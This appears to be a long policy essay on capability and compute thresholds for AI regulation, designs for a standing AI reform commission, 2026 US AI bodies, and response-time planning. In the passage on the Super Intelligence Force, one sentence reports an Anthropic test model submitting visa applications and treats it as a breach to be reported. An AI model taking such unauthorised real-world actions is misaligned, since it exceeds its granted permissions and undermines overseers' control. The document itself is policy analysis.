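Both companies did expensive safety work because of their thresholds. However, a company that writes, measures and enforces its own trigger can reinterpret any part of it when the cost becomes clear. Governments can use these policies as drafts, but they should not count on a company to stop at a stated level.

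### Thresholds in law go out of date

Laws mostly avoid the problem of testing capability by basing their triggers on computing power or cost. These are easier to measure, but the level of capability they indicate changes quickly.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would initially have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the bill allowed only inflation adjustments to the cost threshold. If training became cheaper, dangerous models could have fallen below $100 million, and the agency could not have included them. Governor Newsom made a similar objection in his veto message, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones.

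The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and Sanders's S. 5493 uses the same threshold for its pause. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate it grows tenfold in about a year and a half, so the threshold soon becomes outdated, covering many ordinary models instead of only a few leading ones.

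Better methods let developers achieve the same performance with less computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) estimated that the amount needed was halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, about 27 months after a model was trained with 10²⁵ operations, a developer could match it using a tenth as many. The law would then presume a risk in the old model but not in an equally capable new one.

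Legislators can deal with this by letting someone else update the number.

| Law or bill | Main threshold | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | A state agency, for the computing figure only |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects |

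The European method is the quickest of those now in force. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold is not risky, so the threshold only determines which of them has to make a case. This arrangement suits a threshold based on a poor indicator, provided the Commission has enough technical staff to judge the arguments.

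An agency that can change which models a rule covers can also weaken the rule. Congress could reduce that danger by letting the agency add models on its own but requiring a vote before it exempts any. Companies would reasonably want a right of appeal in return.

### Medicare's funding warning

Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, has had a trigger of this kind since 2003. Each year, its trustees estimate whether general government revenue will pay for more than 45 per cent of Medicare's spending within the next seven fiscal years. If they project this in two consecutive reports, they issue a funding warning. The president must then propose legislation within 15 days of the next budget, and Congress must consider it under a faster procedure.

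This trigger has an indicator, someone to measure it, a level, a responsible actor and a deadline. The trustees issued a warning every year from 2007 to 2013. President George W. Bush sent Congress a bill in February 2008, but the House voted that July to suspend the faster procedure, and suspended it again for the next two years. President Obama sent no bill in response to the later warnings, and Congress never passed a law under the procedure. The trustees began issuing warnings again in 2018.

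The trigger failed partly because the action it required was too weak. A president can satisfy the duty with a bill that has no chance of passing. The override was also very easy to use, because either house can change its own rules. A president who ignored the duty faced no consequences. The executive branch treats the duty as advisory, arguing that the Constitution leaves the president to judge which measures to recommend.

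The warning was easier to dismiss because its indicator measures where Medicare's money comes from, not whether the programme costs too much. Congress had designed the parts that cover doctors and prescription drugs to rely mostly on general revenue, and many Democrats therefore saw the 45 per cent line as an arbitrary attack on the programme. The seven warnings show that politicians who never accepted an indicator will feel little pressure when it reaches its threshold, but they are not seven clear cases of politicians ignoring a danger.

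In 2010 Congress tried a stronger default with the Independent Payment Advisory Board, whose savings proposals would have taken effect unless Congress replaced them.

### Pension rules that adjust themselves

Some pension laws change payments or the retirement age without a new vote. The OECD's *Pensions at a Glance 2021* found that about two thirds of member countries had some automatic adjustment in their compulsory pensions. Such rules let politicians make an unpopular decision once, years before most people feel its effects, though later politicians can still reverse it.

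| Country | Automatic rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Pensions grow more slowly, or fall, when the system's liabilities exceed its assets | Politicians softened the formula before the first cut, but pensions still fell in 2010, 2011 and 2014 |
| Germany | Pensions grow more slowly when there are more pensioners for each contributor | A 2009 guarantee ruled out cuts in cash terms, and a later law set a minimum pension level |
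| Spain | A 2013 law would have lowered new pensions as life expectancy rose, starting in 2019 | Parliament postponed the rule in 2018 and repealed it in 2021, before it had ever applied |
| Slovakia | From 2017 the retirement age rose with life expectancy | Parliament replaced the link with an age limit in 2019 and restored it in 2022 |
| Japan | A 2004 law held increases below inflation | The rule did not apply when prices fell, so it first took effect in 2015 |

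These are well-known cases and not a random sample, so they don't show how often automatic rules fail. They suggest that such rules are most vulnerable when they are about to hurt many voters at once. Spain and Slovakia abandoned theirs under that pressure. Japan's rule failed instead because it included an exception for falling prices, which turned out to be common.

Sweden's automatic pension rule is the most encouraging case. After the 2008 financial crisis, it required a large cut in an election year. The government spread the loss over several years and reduced pensioners' taxes, but it let pensions fall by 3 per cent in 2010 and 4.3 per cent in 2011. Most of the main parties had agreed on the system in the 1990s, so none of them could easily blame the others. The cut would probably have been much smaller if it had needed a new vote. An automatic AI rule could face similar pressure if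 it withdrew a popular product from millions of users, so there is reason to win support from several parties before the rule takes effect.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Triggers between competitors raise another problem, because each can hope that the others will hold back. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this in an experiment with 400 students in Germany, reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012).

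The students played in groups of ten. Each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common pool, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each player €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a danger threshold, each player lost €15. Players could announce non-binding targets and pledges before contributing.

Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions with ten groups each. In the first, everyone knew that the threshold was 150 chips. In the second, the threshold was still 150, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15, but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. The fourth combined both kinds of uncertainty.

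Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, even if they did not know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and the loss became almost inevitable. Players still proposed ambitious targets, but pledged less than the targets required and contributed less than they pledged.

Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each player's incentive to contribute. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, a player who adds that chip pays €1 and saves €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the player, and the chip also returns €0.05, so the player spends €1 to gain €0.20, while the group as a whole gains €2. Each player therefore does better by leaving the contributions to others, even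 though everyone would be better off if everyone contributed.

Narrowing the uncertainty helps only if the remaining range is small enough. With these payoffs, contributing an expensive chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested several ranges in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014) and found a similar dividing line. Cooperation often succeeded when the uncertainty was small and nearly always failed when it was large.

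Players in these experiments did not know where the threshold was, but they did not have to guess when disaster would come, and they could not wait for a warning. With AI, people are unsure both which level of capability is dangerous and when it will arrive. The experiments also involved students playing for small sums, with no authority that could punish anyone, so they are better evidence about voluntary restraint between companies or countries than about laws.

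Putting a known line in a law can help even when scientists cannot locate the real danger. If a company would lose its licence for crossing a published level, it has a definite reason to stop there, whatever it believes about the true threshold. The line won't make the danger better understood, and it will work only if the penalty is credible.

### Automatic action or a duty to decide

Sarma and colleagues advise caution about treating indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. They would use indicators to organise a continuing assessment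 without committing governments to a particular response.

Their last two points are strong, and Anthropic's experience with biology tests supports the first. But past milestones are weak evidence against automatic triggers, because no law required anyone to act when an AI system passed an exam.

Sarma and colleagues want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would require governments to revise plans that assume a long wait. The second example would need a more exact definition before an official could use it, because AI might write most of a company's code while people still chose nearly all the experiments.

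A government that relies on assessment alone can keep assessing until it is too late. British ministers had alarming estimates in February 2020 and did not act on them for weeks. Even Medicare's trigger, which required the president to propose a law rather than just reassess, achieved almost nothing. Officials who must justify an unpopular step can usually find a reason to wait for one more study, especially if the step will cost a company billions of dollars.

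Canada's pension plan combines a duty to decide with an automatic result if no decision is made. Its chief actuary regularly reports whether contributions are high enough to sustain the plan. If they are too low, the federal and provincial finance ministers can agree on a remedy or decide to leave the rate alone. If they cannot agree, contributions rise and pensions temporarily stop rising with inflation, so ministers cannot keep the existing rates merely by failing to decide. This default has never come into force, so it is hard to say how well it would survive a public outcry.

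A government could use the same method for AI, with a different default for each level of the test. In the substation example, success by two of the 20 volunteers could automatically lead to a larger test and closer monitoring of the company. A false alarm would do little harm at this stage, so an error rate of 26 per cent would be tolerable. Success by four volunteers in the larger test would be stronger evidence, and the licensing law would come into force after 14 days unless Congress voted to stop it. Legislators could still decide that the test was wrong or the law unsuitable, but they would have to do so publicly and within the 14 days.

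## Designing a standing body for reform

A licensing law that can take effect within 14 days is useful only if somebody has kept its definitions, tests and staffing plans up to date. Ministers and their advisers change too often to do this reliably, but a standing reform body could. Governments have tried such bodies for decades. One of the most powerful never had any members, though others have changed a great deal of law on small budgets.

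### Mandate and lifespan

Parliament created the Law Commission of England and Wales in 1965 with a very broad mandate to develop, simplify and reform the law. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the public suggested nearly 200 topics for its latest programme, from which it chose ten projects. One is on automated decisions by public bodies, a subject few people would have suggested in 1965. A broad mandate lets commissioners take up new problems like this, but it also leaves them free to choose manageable subjects over urgent ones.

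The UK Climate Change Committee has a narrow mandate. It advises on how fast Britain should cut its greenhouse gas emissions and whether the country is on course, and anyone can check whether the government has followed the advice. But a narrow mandate for AI could soon go out of date if it named a type of model or an amount of computing power. It would be safer to define the mandate by the body's tasks, such as keeping draft laws ready and publishing the decision point for each.

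Some people would prefer a temporary body. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls on Congress to set up a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government. Her precedents are the Aspin–Brown Commission, which reviewed American intelligence after the Cold War, and the 9/11 Commission. Such commissions can attract prominent people who would not take a permanent post, and a deadline makes them finish.

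Congress made only modest changes after the Aspin–Brown Commission reported in 1996, but it reorganised the intelligence agencies within five months of the 9/11 Commission's report in 2004, while the public still wanted action. If a temporary AI commission reported two years before a shock like 9/11, it would probably have dissolved by the time Congress was ready to act, and nobody would have updated its proposals.

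A permanent body avoids this problem but may continue after it has stopped being useful. Texas compromises by reviewing each state agency about every 12 years and closing it unless the legislature votes to keep it. The Sunset Advisory Commission, whose members are mostly legislators, conducts the reviews. An AI body that began work in 2027 on the same terms would operate through the early and middle forecast dates for AGI. Around 2039, legislators would have to decide whether the possibility of AGI arriving in 2050 still justified the expense.

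### Appointment and budget

The Lord Chancellor, a government minister, appoints all five law commissioners. Under a written agreement, the Ministry of Justice has "no involvement in the exercise of the Commissioners' judgement". This arrangement works for subjects such as arbitration, in which ministers have little political stake. If a president appointed the members of a similar body on AI, one who opposed regulation could choose people who agreed with him, or appoint nobody.

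Congress avoided this danger when it created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018. Senior members of congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, which gave both parties a reason to take its report seriously. But the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress cannot appoint people who exercise executive power. Congress can therefore choose the members of a body that advises or drafts, but not of one that issues licences.

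Funding can matter more to a standing body than its legal status. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding the Office of Technology Assessment, Congress's in-house think tank. Under Speaker Newt Gingrich in 1995, Congress stopped funding the office, saving roughly $20 million a year, but it never repealed the law that created it. To bring the office back, Congress would mainly have to fund it again.

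The Law Commission has a core budget of £5.16 million and about 83 staff, three quarters of whom do legal work. It recovers other costs from the departments that sponsor particular projects. This keeps it cheap, but departments with money to spend have a better chance of getting their subjects reviewed.

A levy on AI companies, like the one that will pay for New York's new AI office, avoids a yearly argument over taxes but makes the body depend on the industry. Keeping a body's budget out of the annual spending bills offers only limited protection. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve for this reason, yet in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half. Funding an AI body several years in advance would at least give it time to find allies before a hostile Congress could cut off its money.

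### Access to confidential information

The Law Commission can do most of its work from published law and public consultation, but an AI body could not, because the best evidence about automated AI research is inside AI companies. The public learned of Anthropic's acceleration about a year late, and without much of METR's reasoning.

A congressional committee can use subpoenas to get evidence from AI companies. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests asking staff under oath which models their company is training, how much computing power it is using, and whether it has withheld embarrassing safety tests. Public hearings would inform voters too, but companies will resist discussing trade secrets or security weaknesses on television.

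An expert body could instead receive confidential company reports and CAISI's test results. Its staff would need security clearances but not the model weights, and holding the weights would make the body a target for spies. But outsiders cannot check advice that rests on secret evidence. The privacy group EPIC sued NSCAI over its secrecy, and a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow open-records and open-meetings laws. An AI body should therefore publish its reasoning and put only the sensitive figures in a closed annex.

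### Advising, drafting, forcing a vote and deciding

The power to advise is the weakest a standing body can have, and the easiest to get through a legislature. A body that drafts bills saves time later and exposes problems that a general recommendation can hide. One that can force a vote prevents politicians from shelving its proposals. A body whose proposals take effect unless the legislature stops them is stronger still, because delay then helps the proposals become law.

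| Body | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Law Commission, since 1965 | Drafts bills | About two thirds of its reports implemented at least in part, on the usual long-run estimate |
| UK Climate Change Committee, since 2008 | Advises, and the government must reply | Parliament set the first six carbon budgets in line with its advice |
| NSCAI, 2018–2021 | Advised and drafted bills | Several proposals enacted in annual defence acts, but no settled figure for the share |
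| Texas Sunset Advisory Commission, since 1977 | Forces a vote, because an agency closes without one | About 80 per cent of its recommendations to the legislature since 2001 enacted, and more than 40 agencies abolished outright |
| US base closure commissions, 1988–2005 | List took effect unless Congress rejected all of it | Five lists out of five took effect, closing about 120 major bases |
| Independent Payment Advisory Board, 2010–2018 | Savings would take effect unless Congress replaced them | No members and no proposals |

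These results are not directly comparable, since a Law Commission report may contain dozens of recommendations and a base closure list dozens of bases. Parliament can also adopt a target that the government then fails to meet. In 2024 the Climate Change Committee found credible plans for only about a third of the emissions cuts needed to meet Britain's 2030 target.

The share of proposals enacted can mislead, as NSCAI's record shows. Congress adopted its plan for a low-cost task force on shared computing power for researchers, but did not create the national digital academy or the White House technology council it proposed. NSCAI also proposed raising federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year. A Senate working group recommended the same amount again in 2024, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid*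 (2026). Counting each proposal equally would give the task force as much weight as the increase in research spending.

The base closure commissions have the best record. For about a decade before 1988, Congress made it almost impossible to close a major base, because every member defended the bases at home. Under the procedure used in the 1990s, the defence secretary proposed a list based on published criteria, and an independent commission held hearings and could change it. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If the president accepted it, Congress had 45 days to reject it. Members could vote against closing a local base knowing that the list would still take effect.

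This worked because most members agreed that some bases should close and disagreed mainly about whose. Members of Congress disagree about whether AI needs a licensing law at all, and voting on a package does not settle that. The method would better suit a list of technical updates to an existing AI law, where each company would like an exemption for itself. The base closure procedure lost support after the 2005 round, whose cost rose from an estimated $21 billion to about $35 billion, and Congress has not authorised another round since.

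The power to force a vote does not help a body that cannot agree on a proposal. In 2011 Congress guaranteed a joint committee, with six members from each party, a vote on a plan to reduce the deficit, with automatic spending cuts if it failed. The committee never produced a plan, and the cuts began in 2013.

If an AI testing body closed whenever legislators missed a deadline to renew it, its opponents could also threaten to let it lapse to win concessions on other issues. Something similar happened in Texas in 2017, when a bill to keep several agencies open, including the one that licenses doctors, became a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes. The legislature failed to pass the bill, and the governor had to call a special session.

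### What a duty to reply achieves

Legislators can ignore a draft bill for years. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026) gives several examples. In one of the quicker cases, ministers asked for a review of arbitration law in March 2021, received the final report in September 2023 and had a new Act in force by August 2025, almost four and a half years after the request. A July 2016 report on customers who lose money when shops go bankrupt led to rules on Christmas savings schemes that took effect only in January 2026. In 2019 the government accepted most of a 2017 report on fees in retirement housing, but a later government was still considering it in 2026.

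A duty to reply makes such delays visible. Since the Law Commission Act 2009, the Lord Chancellor has had to report to Parliament on what has happened to the Commission's proposals. The third of these reports, the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission proposals* (2013), describes the duty as yearly. But the eighth report covered five years, from January 2018 to January 2023, and the tenth appeared in February 2026, by which time a yearly series would have reached its sixteenth.

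The British government must answer the Climate Change Committee's yearly progress report by 15 October, and must publish its reasons if it sets a carbon budget at a different level from the one the Committee advised. This forces ministers to take a position on a known date, but it can't make them carry out their plans. A government with a majority can also change the law. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, which had backed the Climate Change Act in 2008, promised to repeal it.

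For AI, a useful reply would have to come faster than a yearly one and contain more than "under consideration". An agency might have 60 days to accept a draft, reject it with reasons, or set a date for its decision. If it missed that deadline, the official in charge would have to explain the delay at a public hearing.

### The Independent Payment Advisory Board

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 gave the Independent Payment Advisory Board more power than any other body in the table had. The board was meant to slow the growth of Medicare spending. It was to have 15 full-time voting members, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate for six-year terms.

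Medicare's chief actuary would compare projected growth in spending per patient with a target each year, starting in 2013. If growth exceeded the target, the board had to propose savings by the following January. These would take effect unless Congress passed savings of the same size or three fifths of the Senate voted to waive the requirement. If the board produced nothing, the health secretary had to write the proposal.

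Congress had also barred the board from proposing to ration care, raise premiums or reduce benefits, and from proposing cuts to hospital payments before 2020. That left mainly payments to doctors, private insurance plans and drug companies, all of which had influential lobbies. Opponents called the board a "death panel" even though it could not propose rationing, and members of both parties disliked giving up control over Medicare.

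President Obama never nominated anyone to the board. A candidate would have had to give up other work and face a bitter confirmation for a job that might have left them with nothing to do. Medicare spending grew unusually slowly in those years, and the actuary never found that its growth had exceeded the target. Congress took back most of the board's early funding, then abolished the board in a large budget law in February 2018. The trustees' 2017 report had expected the trigger to be met for the first time in 2021.

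Doctors and insurers knew what they might lose, so they had a reason to attack the board from the first day. Its supporters could not point to any money it had saved, and the patients and taxpayers who might have gained had never seen it do anything. Leaving the seats empty also seemed to do little harm, because the health secretary would act in the board's place.

A body that acts only after a trigger has to survive until the trigger is met. Suppose its opponents have a 10 per cent chance of abolishing it each year. It would have a 66 per cent chance of lasting four years, a 43 per cent chance of lasting eight, and an 8 per cent chance of lasting 24, which is about how far away the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast puts AGI. If doing useful everyday work cut the annual risk to 3 per cent, the body's chance of lasting 24 years would be 48 per cent.

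The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission, which Congress created in 1997, supports the same point. It can only give advice, but it reports twice a year and congressional staff rely on its figures. It has outlived the more powerful board by years. We can't tell from one failure whether the board failed because it was dormant or because its powers were so unpopular, and both probably contributed. The base closure commissions had comparable powers, but each had a list to review as soon as its members took office.

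For an AI body, this favours keeping the staff at work and leaving only the strongest power, the right to a fast vote, dormant until a trigger. The staff would revise drafts and publish decision points every year. Congress should fill the seats at the start, when nobody knows which companies a future proposal will hurt.

### The AI bodies of 2026

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to form an AI Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee, led by senior defence officials, is to study how advanced AI, including AGI, might develop and propose policies for adopting and controlling it. Most institutions lack such a forward-looking mandate, but this one covers only the armed forces. The committee's main product, a report to Congress, is due by 31 January 2027. Unless Congress extends it, the committee will expire at the end of 2027, before most of the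 forecast dates for AGI.

President Trump's main initiative began with an executive order and an industry agreement, which the White House unveiled on 29 September (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety (Associated Press 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

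On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to determine what responsibility the federal government should have for AI. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that its members include the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day clock, and asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027.

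The Force has access that an outside commission would struggle to get. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches and hacks. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting. 120 days is enough time to collect existing proposals, but not to draft and test a licensing regime. The members also serve at the president's pleasure, so the next president could dissolve the Force on the first day.

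The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 over American objections. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and publish a yearly summary of the evidence, in which they are not allowed to tell governments what to do. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI. The panel could help countries reach the agreement on what AI can do that an international trigger would require, but somebody else would have to write the trigger.

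### The dispute over a congressional committee

The Democratic victory in November 2026 revived proposals for a special AI committee in Congress. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that House Democrats had already considered one in September and that earlier working groups had produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps.

Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for Senate majority leader to support a select committee made up only of senators. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, as quoted in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Chris Van Hollen, one of the candidates, preferred a joint committee with members from both chambers and both parties. He said it would complement the existing committees without taking over their legislative work. The Center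 for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint select committee devoted to automated AI research.

Lau and colleagues report that Van Hollen lost the leadership vote on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he wants a joint committee. In the House, Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. Republican Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense".

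Committee leaders resist a new panel partly out of self-interest, because a popular subject brings them power and attention. They also have a fair point. Their committees employ the people who know export controls, labour law or defence procurement, and a new panel would need months to hire its own.

The dispute might end like an earlier one over climate change. In 2007, Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on the issue over the objections of John Dingell, who chaired the energy committee. The select committee had no power to write legislation. The climate bill that passed the House in 2009 came from the energy committee, and Republicans shut the select committee down when they took control in 2011. A similar AI panel could hold good hearings but would be a poor place to keep draft laws for ten years.

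The House will settle much of this when it adopts its rules in January, as National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) explains. A simple majority can create a House select committee. Congress can create a joint committee without the president's signature, but doing so would probably take 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, including at least four Republicans.

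A body established by statute is harder to create. Trump could veto the bill, and Wiblin notes that an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would still need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A bill by Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim for a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department faces the same obstacle.

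Some House members have formed an informal group rather than wait for a formal body. Lau and colleagues describe a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members from both parties, which plans to assess AI incidents quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. The caucus can begin work at once, but it cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

### A worked specification

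The following design is for an American AI Reform Commission that would work for Congress. The numbers are illustrative, but each choice is based on something that worked or failed in an earlier body.

| Choice | Specification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Keep draft laws ready for three named thresholds and publish the decision point for each every year | The Law Commission's drafts do become law, and the Dutch delta commissioner has been good at identifying when decisions are due |
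| Lifespan | 12 years, then one further year if Congress misses the vote on renewal | Texas forces a review, but its 2017 crisis is a warning against sudden closure |
| Appointment | The four party leaders in Congress choose two members each, and those eight choose a chair. The head of the Government Accountability Office fills any seat left empty for 90 days | NSCAI gave both parties a stake, while the Medicare board never had members |
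| Budget | $20 million a year for about 80 staff, paid three years in advance | The Law Commission is about this size, and Congress closed its technology office by cutting off the money |
| Information | Companies' confidential reports and CAISI's test results, but no model weights | The public evidence arrives too late |
| Power | Draft laws at any time, and force a vote within 60 days once a trigger is met | Base closure lists took effect because Congress could not ignore them |
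| Duty to reply | Agencies answer each draft within 60 days or explain themselves at a hearing | The Lord Chancellor's reports slipped when they had no firm date |

In an ordinary year, the commission's staff would revise the drafts, rehearse them with the agencies that would have to carry them out, and publish objections. The commission would not test models, which is CAISI's job, or grant licences. Revising and rehearsing the drafts would also prepare Congress for the kind of shock Wiblin expects, in which politicians' willingness to act could suddenly become 10 or 100 times greater. He thinks people should therefore write good legislation now, while they have time to think.

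In the earlier example of a four-year licensing regime, drafting and passing the law still take two years even if CAISI already has the staff and tests. With an up-to-date draft, one month for final changes and a vote within 60 days, those two years could shrink to about three months.

The guaranteed vote is the least reliable part of this calculation. Congress cannot bind itself, and the House suspended the fast-track procedure for Medicare's funding warning as soon as it became inconvenient. The commission's proposal could also lose the vote. Without the guaranteed vote, the commission would still save most of the drafting year, which is probably a fairer estimate of its benefit.

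Because Trump might veto the commission, Congress could begin with a smaller version. A joint committee could supervise a drafting staff, and Congress could fund the work through its own annual spending bill. Wiblin points out that presidents find it hard to veto bills that keep the government running. This version would be easier for a later Congress to close, but it could start in 2027.

### Capture, duplication and democratic mandate

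People who understand advanced AI often work for the companies that build it, or used to. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired NSCAI while he held investments in AI, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that more than 50 advocacy groups want congressional leaders to keep allies of big technology companies from chairing the committees that handle AI.

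Congress can require commissioners to sell their shares in AI companies and wait two years before working for one. But strict rules will exclude some of the best-informed candidates, and money is only one source of bias. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which controlled nuclear legislation from 1946 until the 1970s, came to promote the industry it was supposed to supervise. An AI commission could equally come under the influence of people who want to stop the technology. Fist and colleagues would reject any new regulator that is likely to concentrate power in a few companies. A commission that only drafts legislation poses less of this risk, though a company that shapes the draft may get an exemption into the eventual law without many people noticing.

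The objection that a new body would duplicate existing work is at least as serious. CAISI, the Pentagon committee, the Super Intelligence Force, the House caucus and half a dozen congressional committees already deal with parts of the problem, and the same few experts advise many of them. None is specifically responsible for keeping civilian reforms ready for ten years, but the task may not need a new institution. The Government Accountability Office already assesses technology for Congress and has long experience handling classified information. Giving it 20 lawyers and a duty to maintain the drafts would cost perhaps $5 million a year. If that worked, Congress could save most of the $20 million, though an office with hundreds of other duties might neglect this one in quiet years.

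Voters can remove a senator who supports a bad AI law, but not the unelected commissioner who wrote it. A forced vote on a whole package makes this worse, because elected members cannot change the parts they dislike. That may be acceptable for choosing which tests a licence applicant must pass, but it is much less so for deciding who should pay for a basic income, where reasonable voters want different things and experts cannot settle who is right. On such subjects the commission should draft at least two alternatives and Congress should remain free to amend them, even though this will take longer.

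## Testing whether a plan would work

A government can have a drafted law, a trigger and a commission to maintain them, and still act too late because the steps between them are slow. Officials can check for this by measuring three delays: from an event to the moment the government notices it, from notice to a decision, and from the decision to its effect, which is the lead time. A plan fails if

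time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect > time available,

where the time available runs from the event until it is too late to prevent serious harm.

The trigger for the power-grid licence, described earlier, illustrates this calculation. CAISI tests the leading models every three months, each test lasts a week, and the licensing law takes effect up to 14 days after a model crosses the capability threshold. Suppose a company finishes a dangerous model the day after a test and plans to release it 60 days later.

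| Step | Tests every three months | Tests every month |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next test | 91 days | 30 days |
| Carry out the test | 7 days | 7 days |
| Bring the law into force | 14 days | 14 days |
| Total | 112 days | 51 days |

Most of the delay comes from waiting for the next test, not from the 14-day deadline. With tests every three months, the licence comes into force 52 days after the release. With monthly tests, it would come into force nine days before the release, or 21 days after it if the President used the one 30-day postponement allowed.

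In early 2020, the slowest step in Britain's response to COVID-19 was deciding to lock down. The World Health Organization's office in China heard about unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the WHO issued its first situation report three weeks later, on 21 January. Perfect detection would have saved Britain those three weeks at most. Britain took almost nine more weeks to lock down, on 23 March. Daily deaths kept rising for roughly two weeks after that, because many people had caught the virus before the lockdown.

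### Readiness scores and deaths from COVID-19

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index two months before the first reports of COVID-19 from Wuhan. It scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, using public information to answer 140 questions. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) reported that no country was fully prepared. The United States ranked first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second, according to CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps*.

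Both countries went on to have very high death tolls. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that by July 2020 countries with higher scores had, if anything, reported more deaths per million people, with a correlation of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1. Once they allowed for other differences between countries, the score did not predict deaths, but age did. Each extra percentage point of the population over 65 was associated with about 10 per cent more deaths.

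Countries with high scores did not detect their first case much sooner either. The countries rated best prepared found theirs a median of 26 days after 31 December, and those rated least prepared after 27. That comparison is weak because only two countries in the least-prepared group had reported a case by the cut-off date. But the volume of air travel from China explained most of the difference in timing, and the score very little.

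These early results were partly misleading. Countries that test more people also count more deaths, and countries with high scores tend to have older populations. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (Markovic, Salom et al., 2022) attributes much of the paradox to misclassified deaths, age and the earlier arrival of the virus in rich countries. The result also depends on the date of the comparison. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) found that the correlation between scores and death rates in the larger EU countries and the UK was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021.

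The largest study to correct for age and under-reporting covers 183 countries. In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) divided each country's *excess deaths*, the deaths above the normal number for the period, by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at American rates for their age. The correlation changed from 0.11 to −0.39 when they used this ratio, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths. After adjusting for income, they found that a score five points higher on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

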